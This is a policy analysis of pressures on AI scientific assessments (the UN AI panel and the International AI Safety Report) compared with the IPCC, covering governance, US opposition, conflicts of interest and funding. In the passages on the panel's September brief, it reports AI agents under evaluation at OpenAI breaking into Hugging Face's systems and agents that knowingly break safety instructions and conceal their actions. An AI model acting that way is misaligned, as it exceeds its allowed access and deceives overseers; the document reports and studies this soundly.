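A rival report threatens a national body more than it threatens the IPCC, because one government can publish the rival, dismiss the original authors and let the rival's authors write under the official title. Readers who want the National Climate Assessment may then find only the new authors' version. If a government published a rival to an IPCC report, the IPCC would still publish its own, and the government would have to persuade others to prefer the rival. It could more easily use the rival at home to justify ignoring the IPCC.

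National bodies have one protection that the IPCC lacks. Two campaign groups used American law to obtain the emails behind the Energy Department's report less than six months after suing. The IPCC cannot make a member government reveal how it prepared a report, or whom it consulted before objecting to a sentence in a summary.

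## The AI panels and the pressure already placed on them

No single government can dismiss the people who write the two main international AI assessments, and no government approves their text line by line. The United States has still opposed both assessments, and researchers and journalists have questioned the UN AI panel's independence.

### The UN AI panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, sets out the UN AI panel's mandate. The 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Their annual report summarises existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. They can add shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. Military uses of AI are outside their mandate.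 The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and the co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, drew up the list of members. An open call in September and October 2025 attracted more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations. About one applicant in 65 got a place. Governments could nominate people, and Guterres had to give their nominations "due consideration" but did not have to accept any. He could not choose UN employees, or more than two people from any one country or employer. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates first: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

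The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists members from 37 countries. Most are university researchers. On 3 March 2026 the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The members had less than five months between their appointment and the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, where the UN had planned to present the panel's first annual report. The panel instead published a preliminary report on 1 July and said its first comprehensive report would follow in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The preliminary report took 20 weeks in total, while the IPCC normally spends 16 weeks on expert and government review alone.

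On 19 June, the co-chairs explained to the Assembly how the panel had worked (UN transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Seven working groups each covered a subject, such as the economy or human rights. Every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent editorial decisions. Bengio said the panel might later set up a way to consult outside experts.

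### Governments at a distance

Unlike the IPCC, the UN AI panel has no plenary of governments that approves its text and no rules of procedure agreed by governments. Oweke, who negotiated the resolution on behalf of 134 developing countries, explains why. Developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel on administration and governance, and more say in nominating experts. Developed countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed much more easily that technology companies should not influence the panel.

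Oweke was on one side of this dispute, but the resolution fits his account. Developing countries seem to have got a weak version of each request. Guterres had to consider governments' nominees, and the Assembly can give the co-chairs its views but cannot instruct them.

Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel either, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the members to write their own rules. This makes it hard for a government to use procedure to delay a report. It also means the panel started work without agreed answers to basic questions, such as what happens when members disagree or who decides whether someone has a conflict of interest. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the British representative urged them to settle and publish how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, according to the UN's account of the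 meeting.

Governments also wanted to keep UN staff away from the content. Oweke writes that UN bodies compete for mandates and money, and that governments were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They asked for support from across the UN system instead. The office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, but the three bodies that now support the members also reviewed the applicants.

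The Assembly kept the power to decide, in its 82nd session beginning in 2027, whether the terms of reference of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI should continue. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will be ready in time for a second Global Dialogue in May 2027, so governments may have only one full report to judge.

### The International AI Safety Report

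The International AI Safety Report is older and less formal than the UN AI panel. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the British government led 28 countries and the European Union in launching it in 2023. The report focuses on the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, whereas the UN panel must also assess benefits.

The UK government commissions the International AI Safety Report, and the secretariat is in its AI Security Institute, according to the press release for the second edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire). More than 100 experts contributed to that edition, which came out in February 2026. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), an essay on Bengio's overlapping roles, explains that the chair has authority over the report's scope and the choice of writers and senior advisers.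 Other governments take part through an advisory panel, for which 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one person. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the independent experts had full discretion over its content.

| | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
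|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | The UN General Assembly | The UK government | Its 195 member governments |
| Who chooses the authors | The secretary-general proposes them and the Assembly appoints them | The chair | Working group leaders, mostly from nominees |
| How governments take part | They hear briefings and can give their views | Their nominees advise the authors | They review drafts and negotiate the summary |
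| Who has the final word | The 40 members | The chair and the writers | Governments on the summary, authors on the chapters |

The safety report depends heavily on one government and one scientist. If the United Kingdom stopped commissioning it, no other country would have to take over. Kahl found no record that the government had renewed Bengio's term as chair, which ran until 31 March 2026.

### American opposition

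The United States did not use its first chance to vote against the UN AI panel. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, which it can do only if no member asks for one. A month later, the US delegation openly criticised the UN's role and opposed centralised governance of AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

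In early February 2026 the United States declined to back the second International AI Safety Report. The first edition, in 2025, had named the US Department of Commerce. Bengio confirmed that US officials had commented on earlier versions of the new report but would not sign the final text. The department did not explain its decision to journalists. Officials may have disliked the content, or they may have been avoiding international commitments, since Trump had ordered the US to withdraw from 66 organisations a month earlier. The report was still published, because it does not need any government's signature. The United Kingdom, China and the European Union were among its backers.

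The Assembly appointed the members of the UN AI panel on 12 February, this time by a recorded vote, which the United States had requested. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Many American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the list, as did Russia and China. The appointments needed only a majority, so the United States could not hold them up by objecting, as it might have done under a consensus rule. But the vote ended the formal unanimity with which the panel had begun. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), the G77 group of developing countries regretted the call for a vote.

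Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". According to the UN's account, the United States wanted the organisation to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. Lovelace also warned against ceding authority to bodies that "authoritarian regimes" might influence, and complained that the selection of members had not been transparent.

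The charge of overreach does not fit the panel's work. The panel cannot regulate anything, and UN agencies have long supported scientific assessments such as the IPCC's. The charge is slightly stronger against the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss how to govern AI, but the Dialogue cannot make rules either.

Some of the panel's supporters have since made the charge easier to repeat. In June Ressa told the Assembly that the window to act was open, adding, "That is what we are asking you to do." At the launch of the preliminary report, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to a UN transcript. An article in Tech Policy Press says the panel proposed a UN-facilitated Global AI Fund in response to the concentration of AI in a few countries. If that is right, the panel came close to recommending a policy, which its mandate rules out.

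Lovelace's fear of authoritarian influence is hard to reconcile with the list of members. It includes one person from Russia, two from China and one from Iran, Hoda Heidari, who works at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Only two members are listed as American, but eight, including one retiree, have posts at American universities, and three others work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. No other country's institutions have as many members. One member would also struggle to block a finding. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its content as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in every detail.

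The complaint about the selection is the most reasonable of the three. Guterres had to publish the criteria, but according to IISD he announced the list only on 4 February, which left governments eight days to examine it. He described the review of candidates as independent, although the UN bodies that carried it out now also run the secretariat. The UN could have answered this complaint by explaining how it narrowed 2,600 applicants to 40, but that would not have satisfied the United States, which objected to having such a panel at the UN at all.

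### Ukraine's objection

Ukraine abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said Neznamov's links with Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, could be a conflict of interest. The panel's website lists him as managing director of "human-centric AI" at that bank, Sberbank, and as chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission.

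Ukraine is at war with Russia and would probably have opposed any Russian nominee with official connections, but its objection was specific and easy to check. Ukraine supported the panel itself and had joined the European Union's statement welcoming it. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name without voting against the other 39.

The same reasoning would apply to members who work for private companies with a stake in AI. Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at big American technology firms, some of which critics have accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. One of the four is Silvio Savarese, chief scientist of the software company Salesforce. The count leaves out several founders of smaller companies, such as Román Orús of Multiverse Computing. An employer's interest is a reason to ask which discussions a member stays out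 of, though it does not prove that the member is biased.

### The July report and the American response

The preliminary report's central warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. Governments discussed it at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, one of several international AI meetings held that summer and described by Brookings, an American think tank.

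The United States does not appear to have commented publicly on the report. Officials may have stayed silent deliberately, since an attack would have drawn attention to a document that most Americans had never heard of, or they may have seen no need to reply to a preliminary, nonbinding report. There is no public evidence that the administration tried to change the text or to stop the two American members from working on it.

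Ressa told the Assembly that members had felt the pull of governments and of a field that industry largely funds. "We have held the line," she said, but she named no government or company and gave no example. Her remarks are therefore weak evidence of outside pressure, and may refer only to members' ordinary loyalties. An in-person meeting in Madrid in April had helped the members finish on time, and Bengio ended his part of the briefing by asking governments to keep paying for such meetings. The panel has no guaranteed budget for them. The resolution asks the UN secretariat to support the panel "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions, so the panel has to ask for money from some of the governments whose policies its findings may reflect badly on.

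### Criticism from Umeå

Criticism that would strengthen the panel can sound much like an attack on it, because both often begin with doubts about its independence. They differ most clearly in what would satisfy the critic. A week after the preliminary report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), which argued that the public was being asked to trust the members simply because they are scientists. The paper asked for changes the panel and the UN could make without giving up any of the panel's work. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she had reason to want it to succeed.

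Their best-supported complaint was about money and interests. The report lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology industry. It does not give the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and in-kind help, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. But the resolution calls for contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names only partly achieves that. The details matter for a funder like Spain, which helped lead the negotiations on the resolution, offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting and then became a funder. Spain may simply have been generous, and publishing the sums and terms would make that easier to show.

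Tucker and colleagues also objected that the report smooths over disagreement, although they understood the panel's task as documenting disputes as well as consensus. Ressa had admitted part of this before publication, when she told the Assembly that agreement among 40 people pulls a text towards the centre, so the report would show "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That assumes that all the members who disagreed wanted the text to express more concern. Any who found it too alarming would call it the ceiling, and readers cannot tell how many members were on either side.

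Another objection was that the report's claims about what AI can do draw heavily on figures from developers and groups close to them, even though the report warns that developers carry out many of the safety tests on their own systems. The panel can hardly avoid this, because companies hold much of the best data on their models, but it could tell readers which figures come from a company with an interest in the result.

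Some of the Umeå group's other points are weaker. They found it unclear whether governments filter the panel's text, but the report states that the panel had full discretion, and the resolution gives governments no power to approve anything. They also thought the report dwelt too much on the failings of untested regulation and too little on laws already in force, and that this imbalance might encourage governments to act rashly. Their example was a US order in June 2026 that made Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. That order came before the report, so it shows only that a government can act this way without encouragement from the panel.

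They made a better case about the choice of topics. The report gives more space to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risks than to the everyday harms of existing systems, which matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to explain how it had ranked its priorities, but did not question these members' integrity. The emphasis may well be justified, but without an explanation readers cannot tell whether it reflects a judgement about the evidence or the panel's membership.

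Others disputed the report's content. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, praised a passage that traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, but thought the report as a whole hides the people who make those decisions. Disputes about what a report should have concluded or emphasised are normal for a scientific assessment, and the panel can answer them in its next edition.

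### Ties to the industry's funders

A more damaging accusation came in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, whose technology the panel assesses. Ahmed also reported that the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

That may be less of a concession than it sounds. Companies pay for so much AI research that any serious check of 40 specialists in the field would find some conflicts. An acknowledged conflict is a problem mainly if nobody has dealt with it. Kahl writes that the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interest before nomination and, where necessary, agreed on measures such as recusal from particular decisions. But the July report contained no individual declarations, so readers could not tell from it which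 members had conflicts or what they had agreed to stay out of.

The panel could largely answer both the Byline Times story and the criticism from Umeå by publishing the declarations and recusals. But the Byline Times story is easier to misuse, because someone who wants to dismiss the panel's findings can quote the headline and ignore the question of how the UN handled the conflicts.

Four days before the story appeared, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had shown it was willing to criticise OpenAI. In its first thematic brief, summarised in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found lapses in basic cybersecurity. More seriously, it found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt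 goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of human control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

The brief is good evidence that neither American opposition nor ties to the industry's funders had kept the panel from criticising a leading American company. It is weaker evidence that the panel is unbiased, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete and a finding that embarrasses one might help the other. The panel also took a risk by moving so fast. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were gathering in New York, and Oweke notes that thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. An error in a brief would give hostile governments a much better argument than any they had in February.

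Kahl raised a different question about Bengio, who holds advisory posts with several governments and organisations. In April 2025 the British government announced that it would give Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, a £720,000 contract without competition to support the International AI Safety Report. The practical reason was that the report needed researchers and writers who answered to its chair. Officials assessed possible conflicts of interest but have not published the assessment. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the assessment or a summary of it, a minister replied that the law required only confirmation that an assessment existed.

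Bengio also sits on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British fund for AI safety research. The fund awarded up to £697,756 over 21 months to a project he leads at LawZero, a non-profit he founded. The government told the Lords that the board plays no part in choosing which projects get money. It did not answer when asked which interests board members had declared and whether any had stood aside. Kahl made no allegation against Bengio and described the UN's selection process as a good example of how to handle such conflicts. The concern was that each institution checks only its own appointment or contract, so perhaps nobody looks at how the roles affect one another.

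Bengio's leading role in both assessments also means that when they give the same warning about catastrophic risk, their agreement carries less weight than it would from two entirely separate groups. His influence was limited, though, because each report had many other authors who could overrule or persuade him.

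## Which pressures carry over to AI panels, and which defences work

A government that dislikes the IPCC's work can campaign against its chair, object to a sentence, refuse to agree on a date, stop paying or skip meetings. Most of these options are weaker against the two AI assessments, because no group of governments has to approve their text or timetable. Attacks on authors, shortages of money and rival reports could still hurt the AI assessments as much as they hurt climate assessments. The companies that build AI also hold much of the evidence, which gives them a power over the assessments that oil companies never had over the IPCC.

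### Each route compared

| Pressure | UN AI panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the chair | Mostly closed: the 40 members elect the co-chairs, though the General Assembly appoints the members | Open to one government, because the United Kingdom commissions the chair |
| Blocking or editing text | Closed: no government approves it | Mostly closed: governments' nominees comment and the chair decides |
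| Delaying the report | Mostly closed: the panel has to present it at the yearly Global Dialogue | Mostly closed, unless the United Kingdom stops its support |
| Cutting money | Open: the panel relies on voluntary donors | Open to the United Kingdom |
| Withdrawing scientists | Partly open: members serve personally but have employers | Partly open, for the same reason |
| Attacking authors | Open | Open |
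| Publishing a rival report | Open | Open |
| Withholding evidence | Open to companies | Open to companies |
| Ending the assessment | Open to the General Assembly | Open to the United Kingdom |

Governments can most easily influence the UN AI panel by requesting work from it. In June 2026, the *EU Statement* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, from cybersecurity to the labour market. China had already urged the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries with little AI expertise, as a "core issue", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel said in July that it was ready to take on new tasks from governments.

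Such requests are legitimate, and governments have far more say over the IPCC, where they agree on the outline of every report. But 40 people with other jobs can write only a few briefs a year. Enough requests could crowd out a subject that some governments would rather avoid, without anyone having to object to it openly.

A possible rival to the UN AI panel appeared in the same week as the panel's July report. The news site Common Dreams cited an Axios report that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, was convening an AI for Good Global Commission. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, president of Rwanda. Its first meeting was due on 8 July, the day after the Global Dialogue ended. Unlike the rival report that the US Energy Department published in 2025, the commission is not a scientific assessment. But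 the ITU also provides staff for the panel, and Salesforce employs one of the panel's members. If the commission's advice were more favourable to the industry than the panel's, companies could quote it as the UN's view.

### Majorities, consensus and a chair who decides

A majority of governments removed Robert Watson as IPCC chair in 2002, and a majority appointed the UN AI panel's members in February 2026 despite American opposition. Majority voting protects scientists from a few hostile governments but not from many. Consensus would have protected Watson if the IPCC had kept to it, but it also lets a few governments delay decisions, as they have done with the IPCC's timetable.

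The objectors to the UN AI panel were far from winning. Even if every government that did not vote for the list had voted against it, it would have passed by 117 votes to 76. To defeat it, the United States would have needed all 76 votes and another 21 from governments that voted for the list.

Objectors may have a better chance at the Assembly's review of the panel, in the session that begins in 2027. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), governments "may" decide then whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. On a plain reading, the panel does not lapse if they decide nothing, though the Assembly will have to appoint new members when the current members' terms end in early 2029. Governments will probably first try to agree without a vote, as they did in August 2025. In such talks, a few governments could demand more control over nominations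 in return for their agreement. Supporters could refuse and call a vote, and they would have less to lose by doing so than in 2025, because the panel no longer has unanimous support.

The panel's internal rule is less clear. The EU asked in June how the panel settles scientific disagreements, and the panel's July report describes a "broad consensus" but gives no threshold. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the safety report's chair tries to get the government-nominated advisers to agree and decides alone if they don't. No government can block a report under this rule, which helps explain how the second edition could appear without American backing, but the report can be no more credible than its chair when the advisers are divided.

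### Where the climate comparison breaks down

An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, which would be far too slow for AI. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel wrote that report in the three months after its first meeting, with more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person.

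Speed gives opponents less time to organise, and missing a deadline matters less when another report will follow within a year. But speed also leaves little time to find mistakes. The July report mentions an "OECD–general purpose AI partnership", apparently a wrong expansion of GPAI, which stands for the Global Partnership on AI. The disclaimer describes members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably a mistake for "unanimous". Neither slip affects a finding, but both got through a process that is supposed to catch errors that are much harder to spot. The false date for the Himalayan glaciers got through two full rounds of IPCC review.

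A bigger difference is who owns the evidence. Public agencies in many countries run weather stations, so the inquiries into the stolen emails could compare one group's temperature record with others. An oil company could dispute thermometer readings but not withhold them. In AI, private companies developed 91% of notable models in 2025. According to the United Nations, the companies also design most of the methods for testing their models' safety, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

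Many of those companies are in the United States, the country that most opposes the panels. Institutions based there produced 59 of the 107 notable models in 2025, while those in China produced 35. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. When it left the IPCC, it withdrew money and federal scientists, but other countries still had their own climate records. With AI, it could also restrict what American companies tell foreigners about their models.

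There is no public sign that it has done this to either assessment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the reviewers of the safety report that the US government declined to back. They do not list the United States among the countries that nominated advisers. American companies were therefore still willing, at least in early 2026, to comment on an assessment their government had distanced itself from.

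The UN AI panel is also much smaller than the IPCC's author teams. The three main volumes of the current climate assessment have 664 authors and review editors, while the panel has 40 members and seven working groups, or about six people per group if divided evenly. Discrediting one member would therefore do more harm than discrediting one IPCC author. Salvaggio already traces part of the July report's approach to Yoshua Bengio's concern with existential risk. This is fair criticism of an idea, but it shows how easily people debating a report by 40 members can treat it as the work of one.

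Two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are also senior advisers to the safety report, so an attack on either of them could affect both assessments. A large team protects its report, because most of the findings don't depend on the person under attack, but it doesn't protect that person. In 1996 critics singled out Ben Santer from the IPCC's authors, and after the 2009 leak they concentrated on a few scientists, such as Phil Jones and Michael Mann.

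### If developers stopped sharing test results

The UN AI panel assesses existing research and has no right to demand data, so the leading developers could stop publishing their safety test results and stop giving them to outside experts without breaking any of its rules.

The July report's account of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview shows what the panel would lose. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a commentator's blog, criticises the account for having only three sources. Two are by Anthropic, and the third is by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which took part in Anthropic's programme to secure important software with the model. The post calls this a closed circle of self-interested documents, and the report's reference list confirms what the three sources are.

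The complaint is too hard on Mozilla, which knows its own software and can check whether a reported flaw is real, but it is right about the other two. If Anthropic had published nothing, the panel could have said only that the model had helped one organisation secure one browser, not how well the model performed on other software or how often it failed.

For some other questions, the best remaining evidence would come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine.

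| Question | Evidence that would remain | What the panel could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| How capable are released models? | Outsiders' tests of models they can use | A reasonable estimate, though a model may have memorised the answers or find the test too easy |
| How capable are unreleased models? | Almost none | Very little |
| Do safeguards work? | Outsiders' attempts to get past them | That some safeguards fail, but not that any of them is reliable |
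| Do models notice that they are being tested? | Studies of open-weight models, and limited tests of closed ones | That this happens, but not how common it is in the most advanced closed models |
| Does AI cause harm in use? | Incident databases, reports to regulators and records kept by victims | That particular harms occur, but not how often |

The loss would be worst for the most dangerous models. Leading developers have begun to restrict access to models that exceed risk thresholds, which the companies set themselves and no outsider verifies. Outsiders can't test a model they can't use, so the panel would know least about these models.

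Incident records would be useful but incomplete. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology both maintain databases, and the EU will require companies to report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems. These sources record harms but not how often people used the systems, so 50 incidents could mean one in a million uses or one in a billion. Developers have the usage figures but no common standard for analysing them without exposing users' private data.

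AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached Hugging Face's systems. A break-in leaves traces at the victim's company, so the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could probably establish without the developer's help that one had happened. It would be harder to explain why the agents did it. The panel based its September finding about training methods on evidence from the incident and on wider research. Without information from developers, it would have to rely much more on that research, some of which concerns less capable models.

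The panel would also have to decide how to interpret missing results, which do not prove danger. If only some companies stopped publishing, readers could reasonably suspect those companies, since a developer with reassuring results has a reason to publish them. If all of them stopped at once because a government ordered it, readers could infer nothing about any particular model from the missing results.

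A yearly table of which results each developer had shared would make refusals visible and cost almost nothing to produce. It should also record whether anyone outside the company had chosen or repeated the tests. Developers can already publish their best results and withhold the rest, which can mislead readers more than publishing nothing.

### The case for and against government approval

The most detailed plan for an AI panel whose reports need government approval came from researchers working with Oxford's AI Governance Initiative during the negotiations over the UN panel. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a council of 40 governments, elected by the General Assembly, and a committee of 15 to 20 independent experts who would write the annual report. The council would aim for consensus but could approve the report by a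 two-thirds majority, and would need the same majority to change the experts' wording. Any government on the council could add a dissenting footnote.

If all 40 governments voted, 27 would have to agree before the council could change a sentence. One or two objectors, who can sometimes get a sentence removed at the IPCC, would get a footnote instead. The plan's weak point is final approval, where 14 governments could deny the report a two-thirds majority and use that threat to bargain over particular sentences. The proposal doesn't explain what would happen to a report that failed the vote. It offers some protection against quiet cuts, because the expert working groups would publish their own reports and readers could compare these with what the council approved.

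Morse and colleagues argue that some political influence makes governments more likely to find a report relevant and publicise it. The 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, to which Robert Trager also contributed, drew on climate change to argue more broadly that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action. Developing countries also wanted a link to governments, though a weaker one than Morse and colleagues proposed. But Oweke, their former negotiator, sees the UN panel's freedom to choose its own methods as an advantage.

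On the other side, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls line-by-line approval the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem". Developed countries also took this side in the negotiations.

The IPCC's experience suggests what governments would try to cut. In 2014 they removed figures that compared groups of countries by emissions. The closest equivalents in the July report are the data on how much of the world's AI development is in the United States and China, and on how few companies control each step of the supply chain. Delegates from countries with a large AI industry could call these data political, as others did with the emissions figures, and argue that they are a step towards new obligations.

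Approval also gives a report the support only of governments willing to approve it. The Inquirer reported that the United States objected to ceding authority over AI to international bodies. Changing a few sentences would not have met that objection, so approval would probably not have won over the United States.

Many other governments need the panel whether or not they approve its text. According to the July report, most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Guterres promised that the panel would let countries engage "on an equal footing" regardless of their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). A ministry with no AI specialists can use an independent report it did not help negotiate.

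Government review would still help in one respect, because scientists may not notice when they are drifting into policy. The July report calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. It also says that financing from several sources, including a global AI fund proposed by Guterres, "may help" poorer countries. Neither statement is a formal recommendation, but a panel created by the UN was suggesting a larger role for the UN, which is what the United States had complained about. A government reviewer would probably have spotted this.

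Written comments from governments, published with the panel's replies, would provide most of that benefit without a veto. The IPCC uses this method for its second drafts, and its authors decide how to respond. Its eight-week comment period would take up much of a yearly cycle, so the AI panel would need a shorter one, perhaps four weeks, which some ministries would find difficult. Line-by-line approval would take even longer and would give governments a power that the panel could probably never take back.

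### Which defences have evidence behind them

Nomination routes that bypass governments have the best record. The US Academic Alliance kept American scientists in the IPCC after the government stopped nominating them, though it couldn't protect federal employees. The UN AI panel began with an open call, so its two American members did not need the support of an administration that voted against the panel. An open call requires little besides sorting through thousands of applications. Its main limit is that scientists at companies or government laboratories may still need their employer's permission to serve, and the employer can refuse without explaining why.

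Science academies could make the selection of panel members easier to defend. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, IAP, a global network of academies, asks members to help check their nominees, because they know them first-hand. IAP still makes the final choice. If academies had helped to review applicants for the UN AI panel, the UN would have had a better answer to the complaint that its selection was not transparent, and would have relied less on the three UN bodies that now help to run the panel's secretariat. But some academies depend heavily on their own governments, so they should be one route among several.

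Written rules for choosing leaders made the IPCC's contested election of 2015 more orderly than the one in 2002, but they did not stop lobbying and were never meant to. The resolution on the UN AI panel covers the election of co-chairs but contains no rule for removing one or replacing a member who leaves. Such rules would be easy to write now and much harder to agree on during a scandal. A government could misuse a removal rule to force out a co-chair by making accusations, so the panel's members should make the decision themselves, on published grounds and by a large majority.

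The safety report needs rules for succession even more. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a "suitable long-term international home". A year later, its AI Security Institute was still sharing the work with Bengio's institute, Mila. This gives the report some protection if either institute withdraws, but neither could easily replace the British government's money and authority. Publishing a plan for choosing the next chair and host would cost little, but it could not oblige another government to fund the report.

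Publishing members' interests would help with accusations like those reported by Ahmed. Members must already declare their interests to the UN and keep the declarations up to date, but the resolution does not require anyone to publish them. Tucker and colleagues describe several models. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual forms, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, which makes its model the least useful to a scientist under attack.

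Publishing members' interests would give critics material to quote and could discourage applicants who value their privacy. It also does little unless members recuse themselves from work on subjects in which they have a stake. The EU asked the panel for safeguards to keep members' employers from taking part in its discussions or gaining access to them. These safeguards matter more than a list of shareholdings, because a company that knew of a critical finding in advance could prepare its response or put pressure on its employee.

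Morse and colleagues would go further and bar anyone with current ties to industry or government from the main expert committee, but each working group of 15 to 20 people could include up to three outside experts with ties to industry or campaign groups. A ban would be easier to explain than recusal, but the committee would lose people who know how companies build and test their models. Recusal seems better while so much of that knowledge is inside companies, provided the public can see who recused themselves from what.

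A correction procedure would take few resources and has some evidence in its favour. The IPCC took almost three years to admit the glacier error, which made the damage worse, but less than two months to announce corrections to its 2013 summary. The IPCC's protocol would be too slow for the AI panel to copy unchanged, because a fully disputed claim can take more than eight months, and by then the next annual report would be nearly ready. A public list of claimed errors, with a reply to each within a few weeks, would fit the yearly cycle better. It would be especially useful for thematic briefs, since the panel released its first one before editing was complete. Staff would have to sort the complaints first, because many trivial ones could waste members' time, as information requests did at the University of East Anglia.

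There is less evidence on whether recording disagreement protects a panel. The safety report's rules allow advisers to have differing views noted in footnotes or an appendix. *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a UK government notice about these rules, states that the report should also explain where and why experts disagree. Recording disagreement gives objectors an alternative to blocking the text and lets readers see that a dispute exists. When income figures were deleted from the 2014 climate summary, the summary did not record the dispute over them.

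Opponents can quote a dissenting footnote as if it were the main finding, and a member may insist on one to get attention. The panel could reduce this risk by stating how many members supported each disputed conclusion, since readers would learn much more from "34 of 40 members" than from "broad consensus". Tucker and colleagues also want the panel to state how confident it is in each finding, as the IPCC does. This is worthwhile but takes practice. The 2010 outside review of the IPCC found that it had assigned high confidence to claims with little evidence.

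Tucker and colleagues recommend pooled funding so that no government's money is attached to a particular piece of work. It should help with that, but it does not make a panel less dependent on its largest donor. The IPCC has had a shared trust fund for decades and still ran into trouble when the United States stopped paying. The UN AI panel named only four donors in July 2026. If they all gave the same amount, losing one would remove a quarter of the money. The panel has not published the amounts, so losing its largest donor could remove much more. More donors, multi-year commitments and a reserve would protect it better, but they require governments to promise money before they know what the panel will say.

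Tucker and colleagues also want a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat. This partly exists already, since the three staff members who help with drafting take instructions on content from the panel, although the United Nations University manages them administratively. The nine rapporteurs who also supported the July report came from UN agencies and departments with their own interests in AI, including the ITU and UNESCO. Recruiting rapporteurs from universities would make the separation clearer, but the panel would have to pay for work that UN bodies now provide.
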